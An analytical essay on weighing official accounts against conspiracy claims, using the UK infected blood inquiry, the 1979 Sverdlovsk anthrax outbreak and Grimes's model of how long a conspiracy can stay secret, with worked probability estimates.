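Ministers also called the infections "inadvertent" and said that the NHS had begun to screen donated blood for hepatitis C, in September 1991, as soon as it could. The claim about screening was false. A test had existed since 1989. Japan used it that year, and the United States, Australia and most European countries followed in 1990. In March 2001 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Burton, ruled that British screening should have started earlier. Officials advised ministers that they had no chance of overturning that finding, and the government did not appeal. Yet a briefing of January 2004 stated that the test "could not have been implemented before this time", and ministers repeated those words for years.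 John Reid, who had used them as health secretary, told the Inquiry that they were "simply inaccurate".

Campaigners alleged a cover-up, and officials and some doctors treated them as alarmists or opportunists. In May 1983 the journalist Susan Douglas reported in The Mail on Sunday that hospitals were using imported blood products that could transmit AIDS. After a haemophilia doctor complained, the Press Council called the headline "unacceptably sensational". In 1986 officials described the Haemophilia Society's talk of legal action as "sabre rattling". The society asked for a public inquiry in 1998, and Tony Blair refused the next year. Later ministers also refused, partly because, they said, screening could not have started sooner. Carol Grayson, a campaigner, wrote to a minister in September 2003 that the Burton judgment contradicted this, but the government kept repeating the claim. An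 independent inquiry under Lord Archer set out the dates again in 2009, and within months officials were still advising ministers that screening had started as soon as tests existed. Theresa May turned down a public inquiry in September 2016 and announced one in July 2017, after the leaders of six opposition parties had called for it.

In 2003, Occam's razor would have seemed to favour the official account, even though a published court judgment had already contradicted an important part of it. The official account needed one assumption, that nobody could have prevented the infections. The campaigners had to assume that the government had made avoidable mistakes and that successive ministers had then given a false account of them.

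### What the Inquiry found

Doctors had foreseen the danger, although the word "inadvertent" suggests otherwise. They had known since the 1940s that transfusions could pass on a hepatitis that sometimes killed, and in 1946 the transfusion specialist William Maycock called plasma "a potentially lethal fluid". In the early 1970s the NHS began testing donations for hepatitis B, but patients still fell ill, so researchers inferred another cause, which they called non-A non-B hepatitis. Most of these cases were what doctors now call hepatitis C. Many specialists thought it mild, an opinion that Langstaff attributes to assertion and wishful thinking. In 1978 a team in Sheffield published evidence of serious liver disease in such patients. Two years later Diana Walford, a doctor in the health department, wrote in a memo that the infection could be "rapidly fatal" or cause "progressive liver damage".

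Doctors learned about AIDS faster. American doctors reported the first cases in June 1981 and three cases in people with haemophilia in July 1982. Langstaff concludes that by that month some British doctors and officials knew of a real risk that blood products were transmitting the cause of AIDS.

Of the four hypotheses about an institution, concealment after the fact fits these findings best, though imperfectly. Doctors who believed that non-A non-B hepatitis was mild made an honest but careless error. Others continued a treatment they had good reason to distrust.

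The clearest example is Treloar's, a boarding school for disabled children in Hampshire with its own haemophilia centre. Its doctors gave the boys large amounts of concentrate, mostly commercial, and studied the results without telling the boys or their parents about the risk of viruses. From February 1983 they examined pupils for early signs of AIDS, so they knew that the treatment might cause it. They did not change the treatment until November 1984, when they switched to commercial concentrate heated to kill viruses, but they still used some unheated NHS concentrate. When infections came to light, they told the boys that the infections were an unavoidable accident. Of the 122 pupils with haemophilia who attended between 1970 and 1987, about 30 are still alive.

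The Inquiry also investigated missing papers. In 1993 somebody in the health department marked 14 volumes of records for destruction. The volumes covered a committee that had advised on screening blood for viruses, including hepatitis C. The records office destroyed them between 1994 and 1998, while patients with hepatitis C were preparing to sue. In 2000 internal auditors blamed an inexperienced member of staff, but did not find out who it was.

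Langstaff rejected this as speculation in his chapter on the documents. The files had gone to the records office in two batches five weeks apart, which makes a single thoughtless clear-out less likely. Muddle would presumably have destroyed files on other subjects too, and nobody had heard of any such losses. However, ministers agreed to replace the committee on the day the first batch left, so someone may have thought its papers obsolete. It is also hard to see what an individual official stood to gain. Langstaff judged it "more likely than not" that a civil servant had chosen the files because of their contents, but called any conclusion tentative. He also admitted that he did not have a full picture of what else the department had kept or destroyed, which makes the lack of other known losses weaker evidence against muddle.

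Some press reports omitted these qualifications. Semafor's *UK's infected blood scandal exacerbated by chilling cover up, inquiry finds* stated that governments and medical professionals had "destroyed evidence to conceal their misconduct". The inquiry's finding about these files concerns one unidentified civil servant and was made on the balance of probabilities.

A fourth discovery concerned a history the department wrote about itself. A health minister, Yvette Cooper, had asked for a review of old papers on why England and Wales never produced enough of their own blood products. An official, Peter Burgin, completed a draft in 2002. The department then hired medical writers, and the version it published in 2006 omitted the draft's statements that the department had understood by 1980 how serious non-A non-B hepatitis was, and that patient safety had been a reason for making blood products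 at home. It also claimed that very few countries could manage without paid donors, citing an article that had argued nearly the opposite. Langstaff found that people had deliberately rewritten the draft, but probably out of an honest, biased belief in the department's case. None of the people he asked accepted that they had made a material change.

The Inquiry's report concludes that there was a cover-up, though not by "a handful of people plotting in an orchestrated conspiracy". It describes the hiding as "more subtle, more pervasive and more chilling in its implications".

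### Compensation since the report

The Inquiry recommended a compensation scheme in April 2023, and the government said it would wait for the final report, according to the Hepatitis C Trust's *The Infected blood inquiry*. In July 2025, fourteen months after criticising governments for their lack of candour, Langstaff published an additional report that again asked for more of it. He wanted the new compensation authority to let everybody eligible register at once, to work on the different groups of claimants in parallel, and to publish its board minutes and staff guidance, according to Haemophilia Scotland's *Summary of Recommendations* (2025). He also wanted claimants to receive written reasons for clinical assessments.

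In April 2026 the government and the authority opened a channel for complaints about the scheme. A memorial was unveiled at Treloar's on 26 September (Cabinet Office, *Infected Blood Memorial Unveiled at Treloar's School*, 2026).

### How officials can mislead without a plan

Suppose an official defending a department against a lawsuit writes a confident sentence. Another official copies it from the file into a briefing, and a minister reads it out in Parliament, which gives it a minister's authority as well. Lord Horam, a junior health minister in the 1990s, told the Inquiry he had assumed there was evidence behind the words he was given. The officials who gave them to him had assumed the same about the words in the files.

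None of these people lost anything by leaving the sentence alone. Anyone who corrected it would have had to tell ministers that they had misled Parliament, and might have led to expensive claims. Andy Burnham, a former health secretary, told Langstaff that the civil service's response came from "a fear of financial exposure", and Langstaff agreed. Rowena Jecock, who wrote some of the later briefings, said that long-standing lines became "almost hard wired into your mindset". Each of them could have repeated the sentence without knowing it was false or having met the person who first wrote it.

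Silence can spread in the same way. The scientist who told Susan Douglas in 1983 that blood might transmit AIDS, probably Allan Jacobs, the head of haematology in Cardiff, asked her not to name him because it would cause "major problems for me". He could predict how his colleagues would react, so he needed no order to keep quiet. Their response to her article proved him right.

A plot would have required somebody to decide on the falsehood and recruit a succession of officials under four prime ministers from two parties, and everyone who left to keep quiet. The explanation by shared incentives assumes only that departments fear lawsuits, that busy people trust their files and that colleagues punish awkward remarks. All three are common and well documented outside this case, so assuming them lowers the explanation's probability only a little. Yet it predicts most of what made people suspect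 a plot, including the identical wording in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast, the refusals to hold an inquiry and the slanted history. Since both explanations make this evidence likely, it hardly changes the odds between them.

Other evidence does help distinguish a plot from shared incentives. The claim about screening was a poor lie, because anyone could refute it from a published judgment. Plotters would have had reason to choose something harder to check, while people copying an old briefing would not notice the problem. The destruction of the committee's files was also ineffective. Investigators later recovered many of the papers from other offices and from lawyers, and the department itself looked for copies to give to the patients' solicitors. Langstaff thought it almost certain that nobody had organised the destruction "from the top", since they would have done it better. If,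 to use invented figures, such clumsiness had a 60 percent chance under shared incentives and a 10 percent chance under a plot, it would multiply the odds against a plot by six. By contrast, the Soviet Union ordered a false account of the 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk from the start.

But some of the evidence points towards coordination. In a January 1995 letter, Tom Sackville, a health minister, urged a Scottish colleague not to start tracing infected patients before the rest of Britain did, partly because a piecemeal approach would "seriously compromise the Government's defence" that it had acted quickly and uniformly. *After decades of denial the government must finally do right*, an opinion piece in PoliticsHome, alleges "a deliberate policy of denial and cover up", and Sackville's letter gives that claim some support. The letter does not show that he thought the defence was false.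 But people who value a statement mainly as a defence have little reason to check whether it is true, so a false one can survive among them for a long time.

### Does this excuse the people who knew?

Some individuals knew more than they told patients, so explaining the affair by incentives does not clear everyone of blame. On 26 April 1983 Arthur Bloom, the leading haemophilia specialist in Cardiff, reported a probable case of AIDS in a patient treated at his centre. On 4 May the Haemophilia Society sent its members a statement in which he said that he was unaware of any "proven case" and advised them not to change their treatment. Within weeks his centre had guidelines that steered children and people with mild haemophilia away from imported concentrates. The word "proven" may have made the statement literally true, but its readers needed to know about the probable case. Langstaff calls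 the statement a disingenuous half-truth. In the case of a woman who had refused a transfusion during childbirth in 1985 because she feared HIV, he found a decision to deceive, and he wrote of "elements of downright deception" in the affair as a whole.

None of this requires a joint plan, but the lack of one does not excuse Bloom or the doctors at Treloar's. Incentives may explain why a person who knew the truth kept quiet, but the person still chose to. This explanation does make it harder to infer that a particular official knew something because the department did. The 2001 advice about the Burton judgment went to the health secretary's office and many others, so Langstaff is right that the department must have known its line on screening was untrue. Caroline Flint, who repeated the line as a minister from 2005, told him that she had not been aware of the judgment. If that is true, she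 was not lying, though she can still be blamed for not asking. Langstaff holds that ministers have a duty to question the evidence behind such lines, especially old ones that claim perfection.

Another worry is that the same explanation could be given for any false statement, since almost every institution has a reputation to protect. But a minute in which officials agreed to tell the public something they all knew to be untrue would count heavily against it. Langstaff's team went through a vast number of documents, and he reported no such agreement. That is evidence against a plot, though it would be stronger if the department had kept all its files.

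## The 1979 anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk: a simple official account that was false

Anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, in April and May 1979. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, but the victims had breathed in spores accidentally released from a military laboratory. Local doctors later told American investigators that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public-health records. The official account was false from the start, and the people who ran the laboratory presumably knew that.

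Anthrax is mainly a disease of grazing animals. People usually catch it through the skin while handling infected animals, and more rarely by eating infected meat or inhaling spores, the tough form in which the bacterium survives outside an animal. Anthrax caught by eating or inhaling usually kills if untreated. Doctors can hardly tell these two kinds apart by their symptoms, as the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson explained in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988), so the dispute over Sverdlovsk depended on other evidence.

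### Why meat seemed the simpler explanation

In January 1980, a Russian émigré magazine in Frankfurt published the first detailed report, which described an explosion at a military facility, a cloud of bacteria and about a thousand deaths. When the American embassy asked for an explanation that March, the Soviet foreign ministry replied within days that anthrax had broken out among livestock and that people had eaten meat sold illegally.

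American intelligence analysts had by then gone back to satellite images and intercepted messages from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military installation called Compound 19, and learned that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). A secret assessment of March 1980, published in the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Assessment*, concluded that no alternative to a weapons programme adequately explained the events. The State Department agreed that the accident had involved biological warfare stocks, but saw too little evidence that the facility was still producing them. The accusation was serious because the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned such weapons.

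The American account was more complicated than the Soviet one. People kept falling ill for six weeks, but according to textbooks, inhaled anthrax caused symptoms within about a week. Analysts therefore supposed that the first victims had inhaled spores and that later ones had eaten meat from cattle infected by the same release. The Soviet account attributed all the cases to contaminated meat, which could be kept in a refrigerator for weeks.

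Local history also fitted the contaminated-meat explanation. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and a Soviet publication listed 35 outbreaks there between 1956 and 1968. In 1927, 27 people in another Russian city died of what doctors diagnosed as intestinal anthrax, probably from sausage. In Sverdlovsk, vets reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. An American physicist working in the city from mid-April 1979 noticed nothing unusual. Anyone who believed in a release had to assume a secret weapons programme, an accident and a false story that the health ministry was willing to repeat.

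The CIA had asked Meselson for help in 1980. He had long campaigned against biological weapons, and he was sceptical of the agency's case, which rested mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. In the 1980s, Washington accused Soviet allies of spraying a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other investigators found the charge unsupported, which gave him another reason for doubt. Much of the American evidence on Sverdlovsk was also secret, so outsiders had to choose between two governments that each controlled what the public saw of its evidence.

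Meselson had one clue that neither government had given him. A Soviet veterinary journal had named villages where animals died, and the four he found on a map lay in a straight line. He recalled in Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak* that he thought a highway might explain the line.

### What the Soviet doctors presented

Meselson spent four days in Moscow in August 1986 with doctors who had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. Afterwards he told American diplomats that he could not know whether their story was true, but that it seemed to "hang together". He said that if it was false it had been "well-rehearsed", though he did not feel that the doctors were following a script. The cable reporting this, *Visit to Moscow of Professor Matthew Meselson*, also records that he and the diplomats were puzzled about why such a full account had taken so long to appear.

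In April 1988 three Soviet doctors, led by Pyotr Burgasov, who had been deputy health minister in 1979, presented the official account to more than 200 scientists and arms-control specialists in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. They reported 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin, and 64 deaths, all among the intestinal cases. They traced the outbreak to 29 tons of bone meal, a feed supplement, from a plant that had kept no proper records of sterilisation. They said the meal went on sale on 25 March and the first animal fell ill four days later. Their colour photographs from autopsies showed bleeding sores on the intestines. They also explained facts that seemed not to fit the account. Nearly a third of the intestinal patients worked at one ceramics factory, which the doctors attributed to infected meat sold there. They said children had escaped because families saved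 meat for whoever did the heaviest work and schools served only inspected meat.

Meselson called the Soviet account plausible and consistent with what was known about anthrax. He said the American version needed an objective review, and he asked both sides for more data. In his article, the phrase "no evidence of inhalatory anthrax" is part of his summary of what the doctors had said, but Connor (1993) quoted it as Meselson's own opinion in *How the Russians poisoned their own*. Decades later Meselson told Statecraft that he'd had "no great belief" either way, but he seems to have leaned toward the Soviet explanation. According to Wampler and Blanton, he testified at a 1989 Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

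Some American officials were unpersuaded, partly for reasons that required no secret information. *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988), a memo to the CIA's deputy director, granted that the account was plausible to people who had not seen the intelligence. But it pointed out that two-thirds of the patients were men, that nearly all were adults, and that by the Soviet account no household had more than one case. That looked more like an accident at work than like families eating bad meat. The Soviet Union normally had about 17 intestinal cases a year, and this city had reported 79 in six weeks. Earlier Soviet versions had also admitted to few deaths or none. These were good reasons for doubt, but the doctors had a reply to most of them, and a listener could reasonably accept those replies.

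### What the KGB left behind

From 1990, Russian newspapers and magazines printed interviews with Sverdlovsk doctors who doubted the official account blaming meat. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, told President George Bush privately that an accident at a biological weapons installation had caused the outbreak. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted that "our military development was the cause". Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, so he was in a position to know something about the outbreak, and Russia had little to gain from admitting that it had breached a treaty.

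Yeltsin's statement was weaker evidence than it sounded, because he gave no details, was reporting what the KGB had told him, and, as a new president, had reasons to discredit the old regime's generals. Four months later, the chairman of a disarmament committee that Yeltsin had created said he doubted that the outbreak had a military origin.

Better evidence came from two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, who had examined the dead in 1979. When the KGB removed the autopsy reports, the two kept their own notes and tissue preserved in paraffin. They published their findings with Olga Yampolskaya and an American pathologist, David Walker, in *Pathology of inhalational anthrax in 42 cases from the Sverdlovsk outbreak* (1993). The bodies showed the damage to the lymph nodes in the chest that is typical of inhaled anthrax. Thirty-nine of the 42 also had bleeding sores in the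 gut, but the bacteria had reached it through the blood. Only nine had inflammation in the lymph nodes that drain the intestines, which infection from food should have caused.

The 1988 photographs were therefore probably genuine, but they were nearly worthless as evidence that bad meat had caused the deaths. Even if bad meat always produced such sores, 93 percent of these victims had them after inhaling the bacteria, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.08. A photograph of the chest would have been far more informative, but the audiences had only the doctors' word that the lungs showed no inflammation.

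Yampolskaya treated patients in the intensive care unit in 1979 and was one of the doctors who met Meselson in Moscow in 1986. She later helped to refute the meat account, which suggests that at least some of the people who first gave it believed it. Meselson may have been right to sense that the doctors were sincere. But their sincerity showed only that they believed the account, which they may have heard from the same officials who had taken the records. Meselson suspects that the lie began with the people at Compound 19, who would have had good reason to tell Moscow that the meat was bad.

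### Where the victims were on 2 April

Meselson had been asking to visit Sverdlovsk for years before he got there in June 1992. His team included his wife, the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, who went door to door interviewing the families of the dead. For *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) tried to find out where each patient had been in the days before the first illness.

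The team began with a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records in order to pay compensation. Because the KGB had taken the files, the team checked the list against other sources. Of 66 graves in the cemetery section set aside for the victims, 61 bore names on the list and the other five had missing or illegible plates. The list also included 41 of the 42 people whose autopsy notes the pathologists had kept, and 46 of the 48 people whom hospital lists recorded as dead. The team removed three people whose tissue did not show anthrax and added an unidentified man, which gave 66 deaths. It also counted 11 survivors. The true toll may be higher, because the hospital records were never returned.

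The team knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of these 77 patients. It mapped daytime workers at work, soldiers and reservists in their compounds, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home. Fifty-seven of the 66 were in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running south-south-east from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Three of the other nine lived in the strip. The remaining six included a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker, whose jobs might have taken them there.

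The team worked out the date of exposure from five men who lived and normally worked elsewhere in the city but had attended daytime classes for army reservists at Compound 32, next to Compound 19, in the first week of April. One family's diary showed that the classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April, and the earliest patient fell ill on 4 April. According to the city airport's records, taken every three hours, the wind blew steadily from the north-north-west, along the line of the strip, from four in the morning until seven in the evening on 2 April. Winds from that direction made up less than 2 percent of the reports for the rest of April.

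Beyond the city limit, the same line passed through the six villages where livestock had died of anthrax, the farthest 50 kilometres away. In 1980, Meselson had attributed the locations of some of these outbreaks to a highway.

The meat account can explain some of this, but it needs a fresh explanation for almost every item.

| What investigators found | If the cause was meat | If the cause was a release on 2 April |
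|---|---|---|
| Many patients worked at one ceramics factory | The factory sold infected meat | The factory lay downwind |
| Reservists from other districts fell ill | They happened to eat the same meat | They were downwind in the daytime |
| Animals died in six villages in a line | Farmers along one road bought the same feed | The villages lay downwind |
| Cases continued for six weeks | People kept the meat | Spores can stay in the lungs for weeks |
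| No patient in the study was under 24 | Families gave meat to working adults | Unexplained |
| The strip ran parallel to the wind | Coincidence | Expected |

If bad meat had caused the deaths, there would be no reason for the victims to line up with the wind. The team searched for a day when the wind matched, which made a chance match more likely, but the dates of the reservists' classes and the first illness left only about three days to search. If the line had nothing to do with the wind, the chance that the wind would blow within 10 degrees of it on one of those days is at most about one in six. The wind direction alone therefore raises the odds of a release by a factor of only about six. The rest of the support for a release comes from the narrowness of the strip, the laboratory's position at its upwind end, and the fact that people and animals fell ill along a single line.

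The best argument for infected meat was that cases kept appearing for weeks, but it rested on a mistaken belief about how quickly inhaled anthrax appears. Experiments on monkeys in the 1950s had already shown that it could take weeks. If everyone in Sverdlovsk inhaled the spores on 2 April, the slowest fatal case took 43 days to appear. The American analysts had also been wrong to think they needed infected meat to explain the later deaths. The true account, one release on one day, was simpler than either government's. The age of the victims remains unexplained, and the study did not establish what work the laboratory was doing or what went wrong there.

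### How much to discount

In 1988 Occam's razor seemed to favour the meat account because the audience was comparing the two explanations against facts that one side had selected. Invented figures show how much this selection matters. Suppose that a presentation as complete and consistent as the one in 1988 had an 80 percent chance of occurring if the meat account were true. If the account were false and the doctors had all the records and were free to show any of them, the chance might be 5 percent. The likelihood ratio would be 16, and a listener who began with even odds should be 94 percent sure of the meat account. But if officials could decide which records survived and which photographs left the country, the chance of such a presentation under a false account might be 60 percent. The ratio would fall to 1.3, and the listener should be only 57 percent sure.

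The discount depends on how far the interested party could have shaped the evidence, not on who produced it. The airport readings, the list of the dead and the vets' reports were all Soviet, and Burgasov, the main spokesman for the meat account, himself supplied documents on the livestock. But whoever recorded the wind on 2 April 1979 did not know it would matter, and the people who listed the dead for pensions were not thinking about where the victims had been that Monday morning. Somebody changing such records to suit the meat account would have had to foresee how they would be combined on the map.

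Secrecy alone was poor evidence of a release, because the Soviet state also hid natural outbreaks. In 1959, an artist brought smallpox to Moscow from India, infecting 46 people, three of whom died. Soviet media kept silent while teams vaccinated millions, and the full story stayed hidden until the last years of the Soviet Union, according to the Associated Press article *Moscow’s secrecy about a suspected plague case follows a pattern* (2026). Secrecy is similarly poor evidence in the dispute over COVID-19.

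Discounting evidence in this way is dangerous because it can protect any theory from any document or witness. The mistake is to treat discounted evidence as if it supported the opposite conclusion. When a denial is worthless, the conclusion should rest on the other evidence. In October 2026 a worker at an anti-plague institute in Siberia died of severe pneumonia, and Russian officials said that tests had found none of the pathogens she worked with. The officials' record is a reason to give that statement little weight, but not to conclude that she died of plague, for which the Associated Press had only unconfirmed reports.

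In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in the Russian defence ministry's directorate for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, told a newspaper that he had used a computer to compare three explanations for Sverdlovsk, and that sabotage by somebody who wanted to compromise the institute had scored highest. He also argued that one release could not account for the four strains of anthrax that experts had found. But the doctors had said in 1988 that all their samples were of a single strain, from a single lot of bone meal, so his argument undermined the official account he was defending. He said that nobody on the base had fallen ill, although five people on the government's own list of the dead had lived in Compound 19.

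Meselson's investigation avoided this trap mainly because evidence could have disproved the theory of a release. The tissue might have shown infection that began in the gut, or the patients might have been scattered across the city, and accusing the KGB would not have explained why they were scattered. The team also had specific grounds for suspecting the KGB, which had taken the records, and it didn't extend that suspicion to every Soviet vet and weather station.

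Some of the livestock documents mentioned a sheep slaughtered on 28 March, five days before the supposed release, and another that died on 3 April. If the first sheep had anthrax, it could not have caught it from a release on 2 April. The investigators counted only animals with a documented diagnosis, the earliest of which died on 5 April, but they printed the earlier dates so that readers could judge for themselves. A defender of the official account, which blamed contaminated meat, can still cite the first sheep, but would also have to explain why 60 of the 66 patients on the map had lived or worked downwind of a military laboratory.

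## How long a secret can be kept: a mathematical model and two syphilis studies

The false Soviet account of the Sverdlovsk deaths lasted about thirteen years, and many people expect every plot to be exposed eventually. They most often use Occam's razor to argue that a conspiracy theory assumes a great many people have kept silent, and that somebody would have talked by now.

The argument starts from something true, since a theory that needs more people to keep quiet is, other things being equal, less probable. How much less depends on how many people know the secret, how likely each of them is to talk, and how long they have had to do it. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, combined these three quantities in one formula. (He is the scientist who later argued against a laboratory origin of COVID-19.)

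### The formula

Suppose that N people know a secret and that each has the same chance p of exposing it in any one year. This chance is the leak rate. One person keeps quiet for a year with probability 1 − p, and if the N people act independently, all of them keep quiet with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them exposes the secret during the year is therefore

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

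Grimes then treats exposure as an event that strikes at random, at a steady average rate of φ per year. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The chance that such an event does not happen in t years is exp(−tφ), where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance of exposure within t years is thus

L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]).

He assumed that the people involved want to keep the secret and that one leak from any of them, deliberate or accidental, would end it. He left out the chance that an outsider finds out.

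Nobody knows the leak rate of a typical plot, so Grimes estimated it from three secrets that came out. In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme run by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis. In the third case, Frederic Whitehurst, who worked in the FBI's laboratory, revealed that its experts had been giving courts unsound forensic evidence.

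| Secret | People counted as knowing | Years until exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 (all NSA staff) | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 (officers of the whole Public Health Service) | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI forensics | 500 (all the bureau's forensic staff) | 6 | 245 in a million |

To get the last column, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out. If L is one half, then φ = ln 2 / t, and rearranging the first equation gives p = 1 − (1 − ln 2 / t)^(1/N). For PRISM, ln 2 / 6 is 0.1155, and the 30,000th root of 0.8845 is about four millionths less than 1. He took this figure, 4.09 in a million and the lowest in the column, as the best case for conspirators and applied it to four popular theories.

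One of them was that health agencies are hiding the harm that vaccines do. The CDC had about 15,000 employees and the World Health Organization about 7,000, so he set N at 22,000. That makes φ 0.086, or an 8.6 percent chance of exposure a year. For L to reach 95 percent, tφ has to equal ln 20, or about 3, so t is about 35 years. L reaches 50 percent after about eight years. For a faked moon landing, he counted the 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak in 1965 and got 3.7 years. For a suppressed cure for cancer, he counted 714,000 employees of eight drug companies and got 3.2 years.

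The lack of a leak is evidence against a conspiracy, like a thorough inquiry that finds nothing. If a real conspiracy would have had a 95 percent chance of being exposed by now, the lack of exposure divides the odds that it exists by 20. Strong evidence for the conspiracy can still outweigh this. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, compares this to the case of a person who sees her own lottery numbers drawn on television. Her chance of winning was far lower than one in 20, but she is still right to believe that she won.

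### The same leak rate with fewer people

The impressive results come from large values of N. Ross applied the formula to plots of 100 people, more than many Kennedy assassination theories involve, and found that at Grimes's leak rate the chance of exposure after a century is about 4 percent. The next table extends the calculation, using the lowest and highest of Grimes's three leak rates.

| People who know | Even chance of exposure (4.09 in a million) | 95 percent chance (4.09 in a million) | Even chance of exposure (245 in a million) |
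|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000 | 8 years | 35 years | 8 months |
| 1,000 | 170 years | 734 years | 3 years |
| 100 | 1,700 years | 7,300 years | 29 years |
| 5 | 34,000 years | 146,000 years | 570 years |

In his summary, Grimes states that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable", but by his own figures a secret shared by 1,000 people has an even chance of lasting 170 years. The claim makes sense only by the strict standard he uses later, which counts a plot as viable while its chance of exposure is below 5 percent. By that standard, a plot of 1,000 people is viable for about twelve years and one of 125 people for a century. He accepts that small plots can last a long time, and suggests that secrets last mainly because few people share them.

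The choice of leak rate matters almost as much. A plot of 100 people has an even chance of lasting 1,700 years if its members leak at the rate of the NSA's staff, and 29 years at the rate of the FBI's. Grimes gives no way to tell in advance which group a new set of conspirators would resemble.

### Two faults in the mathematics

The formula also gives odd results when N is very large. Because φ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, but the formula uses it as a rate, which has no such limit. If every conspirator were certain to talk within the year, φ would be 1, yet the chance of exposure after one year would be only 63 percent. L would not reach 95 percent until ln 20 years, or just under three, had passed. Under the formula, no plot can reach 95 percent sooner, however many people it involves. This is why Grimes's results for NASA, for the drug companies, and for a vaccine plot that includes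 the drug companies (3.15 years) are so close.

Multiplying the chances of silence for every person in every year gives L = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt), which has no such limit. This formula lowers the estimate for the moon landing from 3.7 years to 1.8, and the estimate for the 22,000 people at the health agencies from 35 years to 33. The fault therefore makes conspirators look slightly more secure than they should, and it hardly matters for conspiracies of ordinary size.

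Readers noticed a different fault within days. Grimes had included versions of the model in which N falls as the conspirators die. For 5,000 people with an average age of 40, the calculated chance of exposure rose to 38 percent after 29 years and then fell. But L is the chance that exposure has happened by a certain date, so it cannot fall. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed this out on the journal's website in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, and Grimes agreed the same day that a changing N needed a different calculation. That March, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced tφ with the sum of φ over all the years, ∫φ(t)dt, which makes every curve rise. His main results had assumed a constant N, so they did not change.

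Another reader in the same discussion objected that three cases, one with a leak rate more than fifty times the others, could not support a general figure. The paper's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. This is a fair defence of publishing the paper, but it gives little reason to rely on the figure.

Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, restated the model in its corrected form, L = 1 − exp(−∫Φ(t)dt) with Φ(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^N(t). He let the number of researchers in the supposed plot grow with the number of published papers on COVID-19, and he worked in weeks, so the leak rate became 7.69 in 100 million per week. If the 886,640 employees of 14 drug companies had invented a pandemic to sell vaccines, the chance of exposure would reach 95 percent after 45 weeks.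 With the same staff and leak rate, the 2016 formula gives about 160 weeks. The results differ only because the unit of time has changed. Since Φ is now a chance per week, the lower limit on the time to reach 95 percent is three weeks instead of three years.

When he modelled public-health bodies alone, exposure took longer. With 52,765 people, the chance of exposure reached 95 percent after 740 weeks, or about 14 years. The paper dealt with claims that the pandemic was a hoax, a weapon, a pretext for vaccination or an effect of 5G radio masts. Its results have almost no bearing on an accident known only to a few laboratory workers.

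### Who has to be in on it

Grimes deliberately counted too many people in his three cases. He included all 30,000 NSA employees for PRISM, though most had presumably never heard of it, because a larger N gives a lower leak rate and so makes secrets look easier to keep. Dentith (2019), in *Conspiracy theories on the basis of the evidence*, grants that this was charitable but objects that Grimes also counted whole workforces for the theories he wanted to test, where a larger N weighs heavily against the theory. A person can work for an agency, or even carry out part of a plot, without knowing that the plot exists.

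The two overcounts cancel if the share of staff who know is the same in both places. If one in 30 of the NSA's staff, or 1,000 people, knew about PRISM, the leak rate among them would be about 123 in a million. If one in 30 of the staff at the CDC and the WHO also knew of a vaccine plot, 733 people would be keeping the secret, and the time to a 95 percent chance of exposure would still be 35 years. The overcounts don't cancel if the theory names five people, as one vaccine theory does.

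*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) describes a radio debate in which Andrew Wakefield claimed that scientists at the CDC had hidden a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Grimes answered that such a plot would need 25,000 to 50,000 people, a number he said his paper had worked out. Wakefield replied that it had taken five. Hagen rightly points out that Grimes's paper had only assumed its figure. Wakefield's claim still fails, mainly because many independent records contradict it.

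Those five scientists also provide a rough test of the leak rate, because one of them, William Thompson, spoke out ten years after they published their study. At 4.09 in a million, the chance that any of five people would speak within ten years is about one in 4,900, and at 245 in a million it is about one in 80. A single case can't settle the true rate, especially one that people know about because somebody talked. Still, it suggests that people close to something awkward may talk far more readily than either figure allows. If so, the argument that somebody would have talked has some force even when the group is small.

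Grimes defended counting whole workforces by arguing that everybody who works with the data in a scientific plot would have to know about it, because other scientists would otherwise examine the false results and expose them. In 2021 he added that the idea of a secret divided into compartments "fails utterly" in medicine, where researchers check one another's claims. Hagen doubts that they check so well. If a few people alter some numbers and get the result their colleagues expected and wanted, the colleagues may see no reason to look closely.

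But even if Grimes is right about checking, his reply makes the head count unnecessary. If outsiders can expose a false finding with their own data, it will fail whether or not the people who produced it keep quiet. The Danish studies of MMR, for example, are strong evidence however many people the CDC employs. If outsiders can't check a finding, only the people who know it is false could leak the secret, and there may be few of them.

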